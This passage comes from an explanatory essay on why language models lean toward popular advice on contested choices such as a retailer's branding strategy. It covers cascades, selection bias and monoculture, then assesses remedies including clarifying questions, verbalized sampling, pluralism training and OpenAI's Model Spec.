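A large majority is therefore excellent evidence if its members tend to be right, and worse than useless if they tend to be wrong.

The theorem doesn't quite support the retailer's formula, in which the ratio of endorsements matters. With independent advisers who are each right with probability *p*, and no reason to favor either option beforehand, what matters is the size of the lead:

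odds that A is better = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(endorsements of A − endorsements of B)

If each writer is independently right 60 percent of the time, eight endorsements against two give odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, that the majority is right. Eighty against twenty give odds of more than 30 billion to 1, although the ratio is 4 to 1 both times. If thousands of writers were independent, a model should therefore recommend the premium brand at odds far higher than 4 to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 are reasonable only if all the articles together contain about as much information as a lead of three or four independent opinions.

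### When writers copy one another

Many matching recommendations may contain no more information than the first few, because people can reasonably follow those who went before them and stop adding information of their own. Economists call this an *informational cascade*. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a standard model of it in 1992.

Suppose business writers publish one at a time. Each has private evidence that points to the better strategy 60 percent of the time, and can read earlier writers' recommendations but not their evidence. The first two recommend the premium brand. The third writer's evidence favors cost-cutting, but that is one piece of evidence against two, so the third writer also recommends the premium brand. Every later writer is in the same position and recommends the premium brand too, whatever their own evidence favors.

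If the first two writers disagree, their views cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. A cascade starts when both writers in a pair are right (probability 0.36) or both are wrong (0.16). The chance that it settles on the wrong strategy is 0.16 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 31 percent, however many articles follow. Their near-unanimous advice is right 69 percent of the time, about as often as the majority of five independent advisers.

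Real writers do gather some new evidence, so this is an extreme case. But even a little dependence limits what a crowd can add. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth as:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

If opinions have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more never raises this above ten. Removing duplicate articles from the training text eliminates only exact or near copies, so a thousand differently worded articles by people who all read the same bestseller would remain.

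### When writers prefer a good story

Articles can also give a misleading impression together even if their writers work independently and describe every company accurately. Suppose 1,000 chains build premium brands and 200 succeed, while another 1,000 cut costs and 300 succeed, so cutting costs works more often. But magazines profile half of the successful premium brands and only one in twelve of the successful cost-cutters, because a new look makes a more entertaining story than cheaper shelving. That produces 100 admiring articles about premium brands and 25 about cutting costs, a 4 to 1 majority for the less successful strategy.

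In Condorcet's terms, the choice of which companies to write about has pushed the typical article's accuracy below 50 percent, so more articles only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Someone who counts endorsements can't detect this without knowing how many companies tried each strategy, including those nobody wrote about.

### When competitors get the same advice

Advice that would help one recipient can also be bad when every recipient follows it. Suppose five chains compete in a region. Shoppers who care about brands are worth $600,000 a year in profit, shoppers who compare prices are worth $400,000, and the chains that serve each group split its profit equally. If three chains go premium and two cut costs to offer low prices, each earns $200,000. If all five go premium, each earns $120,000, and any one of them could earn $400,000 by switching to low prices.

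A model that recommends the premium brand 80 percent of the time would recommend it to all five owners about a third of the time. With greedy decoding, it would do so every time. The chains could avoid some of the damage by distinguishing themselves in different ways, but owners who ask the same model how to do that may get similar ideas.

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyzed how this problem, known as *algorithmic monoculture*, affects hiring. They proved that firms can make worse hires overall when they all rank applicants with the same program, even if the program is more accurate than any firm's own judgment. When the shared program underrates a good applicant, every firm overlooks that person, whereas one of them might have noticed the applicant if they had judged separately.

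Monoculture matters less for advice that stays good when many people follow it. A woman who leaves a controlling partner loses nothing if others do the same, but a student who chooses computer science has to compete for jobs with everyone else who followed the same advice.

### When the default is defensible

Popular opinion is a reasonable default when the writers could see how their advice turned out, had no shared reason to be wrong, and were addressing people like the user. The advice to buy diversified index funds meets this standard fairly well, since anyone can look up the funds' returns and finance professors reached the same conclusion from data. The advice to build a premium brand meets it less well, because it is hard to tell whether a strategy caused a chain's success, many writers on strategy sell consulting or books, and the owner's rivals may be reading the same advice.

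A model should drop even a good default when the facts of a case contradict it. Once the owner says that customers compare every price tag, the fourth premise no longer holds, and a model that still recommends the premium brand should give a reason that applies to these stores. The consequences of a mistake matter too. Common opinion is enough reason to try a premium range in one store, but not to refit the whole chain. If a model has no information about the stores, it should present its advice as the common view, because wording that sounds tailored to the owner would hide how little the advice takes into account.

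### Asking what the user wants

Venugopal, whose scholarship example showed that a model must get its criterion from somewhere, proposes different replies for different situations:

| Situation | Proposed reply |
|---|---|
| The facts allow only one answer | Give it |
| Several answers are possible and the user has supplied no criterion | Ask for one |
| Several criteria are plausible | Give a conditional answer |
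| The user needs a decision | Recommend one option and state the assumptions |

For the scholarship, a conditional answer would be to choose the first student if merit matters more and the second if need does. Asked whether Bengaluru, Mumbai or Delhi is the best city to live in, a model could suggest Bengaluru for a career in technology, Mumbai for finance or media, and Delhi for government. It might tell the retailer that low prices make sense if customers will leave over a small price difference, and that a premium brand makes sense if the chain can offer something its rivals can't copy.

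The paper presents a trilemma: a model facing such a question can't be correct, unbiased and decisive all at once. But it counts an answer as correct only if the answer follows from the facts given, and it considers questions where no single choice does. By that definition, a decisive answer can't be correct, whether or not the model is biased. The practical proposal survives this objection because it uses weaker standards, under which an answer can be correct given a stated criterion and useful without being decisive. Venugopal also rightly points out that calling both options equally good is a claim the facts don't support either.

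Asking for a criterion doesn't always settle the matter. For a scholarship that rewards both merit and need, Venugopal suggests asking how much weight each should get:

score = α × grades + (1 − α) × need

Someone still has to put grades and need on a common scale. If the stronger student on each measure scores 1 and the other scores 0, the first student, who has the better grades, wins whenever α is above 0.5. If grades of 9.5 and 8.7 out of 10 become 0.95 and 0.87, while moderate need counts as 0.5 and severe need as 1, the first student wins only when α is above 0.86. If a committee set α at 0.7, the winner would depend on which scale the model chose.

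When a question states no criterion, several are usually plausible, and the proposed policy also doesn't specify whether a model should ask the user which one matters or give a conditional answer. Asking takes another turn and may get a vague reply. A conditional answer is immediate, but the user has to work out which condition applies, and the model may list only the familiar ones.

Venugopal ran no experiments. The best evidence for asking clarifying questions comes from the financial advice study by Bakshi and colleagues, in which one such question nearly eliminated the unwanted change caused by a mistaken answer. But that question checked a fact and didn't ask about goals. Asking also helps only if the model uses the answers. In the trendslop experiments, detailed descriptions of an organization weakened ChatGPT's leanings but didn't remove them.

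### Arguing each option separately

An owner can instead ask for the best case for the premium brand in one conversation and the best case for cost-cutting in another. Pradhan and colleagues' results suggest that this works well, because the models' own positions barely affected arguments written on request. However, in the small pilot study of strategy advice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to argue for the position it was given.

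The drawback is that the owner loses the model's judgment along with its bias. The owner can't tell from two equally persuasive essays which one describes the stores better, and a skilled writer can make a weak plan sound strong. If the owner then asks the same model to pick the winner, the original leaning may return. It would be safer to ask the model to list in each essay what must be true for that strategy to succeed, such as a cost advantage over the rival across the road, and then check those claims against the chain's accounts. An owner who wanted a quick answer may not do that work.

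### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias, also proposed a remedy called *Verbalized Sampling*. The user asks for, say, five answers with the probability of each, and can read the list or pick one at random, weighted by probability. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical answer when asked for one, but the most typical spread when asked for a spread of answers, which should be closer to what it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly.

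For the retailer, this could undo the exaggeration that tuning adds. If tuning had raised the premium brand from 80 to 94 percent, a list might bring it back to 80. But 80 percent is the brand's share of endorsements in the text, so the popularity prior would remain at its original size. Similarly, in the test with US states, the listed probabilities matched frequencies in a training corpus.

The probabilities are also ambiguous. A 20 percent beside "cut costs" may be the model's estimate of how often people give that advice or of how likely it is to work for this chain, and the owner needs the second estimate. A list is still useful because it shows that a serious alternative exists, but it is less decisive than a single recommendation, and choosing from it at random would make little sense.

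### Training models to cover the range of views

Developers can also train a model to present several views without being asked. The *Overton window* is the range of opinions a society considers acceptable at a given time, and *Overton pluralism* means presenting the reasonable views within it.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small open models to do this. They started with a dataset of social situations, each paired with perspectives written by a model and reviewed by people. They then removed duplicates and made sure each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They also trained a program to recognize when two sentences express the same view.

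During reinforcement learning, the program compared the perspectives in each reply with those in the dataset. It matched them one to one, so a model couldn't get credit for five views with one vague sentence. A reply earned up to 1.5 points for the share of views it covered, 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct and 0.2 for format.

Without points for distinctness, replies kept getting longer as the model added perspectives to increase its coverage. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage made 99 percent of perspectives distinct on the five-view questions, but lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7.

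| Model | Coverage score, questions from the same dataset | Coverage score, separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked for several views | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B on both tests. The trained model's lead over the much larger GPT-5.4 disappeared on the separate benchmark, so part of that lead probably came from learning what the dataset's perspectives look like. Fu and colleagues call these "human reference perspectives", although a model wrote them, and acknowledge that the dataset may favor the values of majority groups.

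They checked whether replies covered the listed views and had a judge model rate the writing. They didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. A retailer who received six perspectives on branding would know more about the debate but would still have to decide what to do. The six perspectives might also leave out the best plan for this chain, perhaps closing half its stores, because few people propose it.

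### More varied is not better fitting

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three easily confused goals, using the example of whether a city should add car-free streets. A model could cover the main positions. It could follow a condition the user states, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first. Or it could match public opinion, supporting expansion half the time if half the public does. A model that meets one of these goals doesn't necessarily meet the others.

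The closest fit of these is what researchers call *steerable pluralism*, in which a model follows a stated condition. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the new answer must follow the condition faithfully, not just differ from the old one. An owner who says that customers compare every price tag needs advice that takes this into account, and a changed answer that doesn't could be worse than the original.

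Matching public opinion is almost the opposite of fit. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how people in 131 countries would answer survey questions. Their method divides each country into groups by characteristics such as age, gender and education, generates several viewpoints within each group, and averages the predicted answers. It reduced the distance from real survey results by 8 to 26 percent compared with an earlier method. Such estimates might be very useful to a policymaker, but even from perfect ones, the retailer would learn only what share of people favor premium brands.

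Variety can also be superficial. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews by five models with human reviews from Goodreads. The study sorted sentences by topic, then grouped whole reviews by their mix of topics. When Gemini 2.5 wrote in the voices of many invented people, its coverage of the human reviewers' topics rose from 72 to 98 percent. Its coverage of the groups of whole reviews rose only from 29 to 34 percent, while a separate set of human reviews covered 98 percent. Raising Gemini's temperature helped less on both measures.

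The models mentioned nearly every topic people talk about, but combined the topics in much the same way each time. Length may explain some of this, because the researchers grouped reviews by counting the sentences on each topic, and human reviews on Goodreads range from one line to several pages. Still, an owner who asks ten invented consultants for advice may hear about more issues without getting ten different plans.

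The retailer's formula shows that variety and fit don't always go together. In this invented example, the text favors premium brands by 4 to 1. Half the owners have facts that favor the premium brand by 3 to 1, and the other half have facts that favor cost-cutting by the same ratio. The last row assumes that asking questions reveals facts that favor one option by 20 to 1.

| What the model does | Recommends premium when facts favor it | Recommends premium when facts favor cost-cutting | Recommends the option the facts favor |
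|---|---|---|---|
| Gives popularity double weight (*w* = 2) | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| Matches the text (*w* = 1) | 92% | 57% | 68% |
| Splits its recommendations evenly | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores popularity but uses the facts | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Matches the text and asks for better facts | 99% | 17% | 91% |

Splitting recommendations evenly removes the popularity prior completely but gives the worst advice in the table, because it also ignores the facts. Undoing the exaggeration from tuning, as Verbalized Sampling might, raises the share of well-fitting advice from 57 to 68 percent. Ignoring popularity while keeping the facts does better, but nobody has a reliable way to make a model do this on contested tradeoffs, because PopDebias needs questions with known answers. Asking for better facts helps most in this example, even though the prior remains.

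These results depend on half the owners being better off cutting costs. If the majority of writers were right about most chains, and the facts favored the premium brand for 80 percent of owners, the model that matched the text would recommend the option the facts favor 82 percent of the time, while the model that ignored popularity would still do so 75 percent of the time. This again supports defaulting to popular advice, but only if the advice's popularity reflects how often it is right.

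More information doesn't always help either, since web search made most models' portfolios more alike in Ross and Lo's study of investment advice.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version on October 29, 2026, says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new part of the Model Spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what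 someone wants.

The passage most relevant to contested questions warns that a model that follows instructions too literally, or just seeks approval, can fail people in situations they didn't anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants," which replaces the person's judgment with the model's. In the document's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their decision.

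For the retailer, this guidance favors pointing out that customers compare prices, asking what the owner hopes to achieve, and then helping with whichever strategy the owner picks. It helps less when the owner states no goal and wants a quick recommendation, because the model then has little intent to be faithful to. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related criticism that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

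OpenAI has reasons for not having its models simply recommend whatever they judge best. It argues that training them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." In its earlier *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI recognized a conflict between staying neutral on politics and helping a user explore ideas freely. It handled such conflicts with default rules, many of which users and developers could override, and told models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also admitted that its models didn't yet fully follow the document.

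Written rules can't keep popular taste entirely out of a model's judgments, because the model has to interpret them. OpenAI once had a reasoning model rank replies by how well they followed the Model Spec, to compare its rankings with people's. OpenAI warned that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the rules, including one about fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum."
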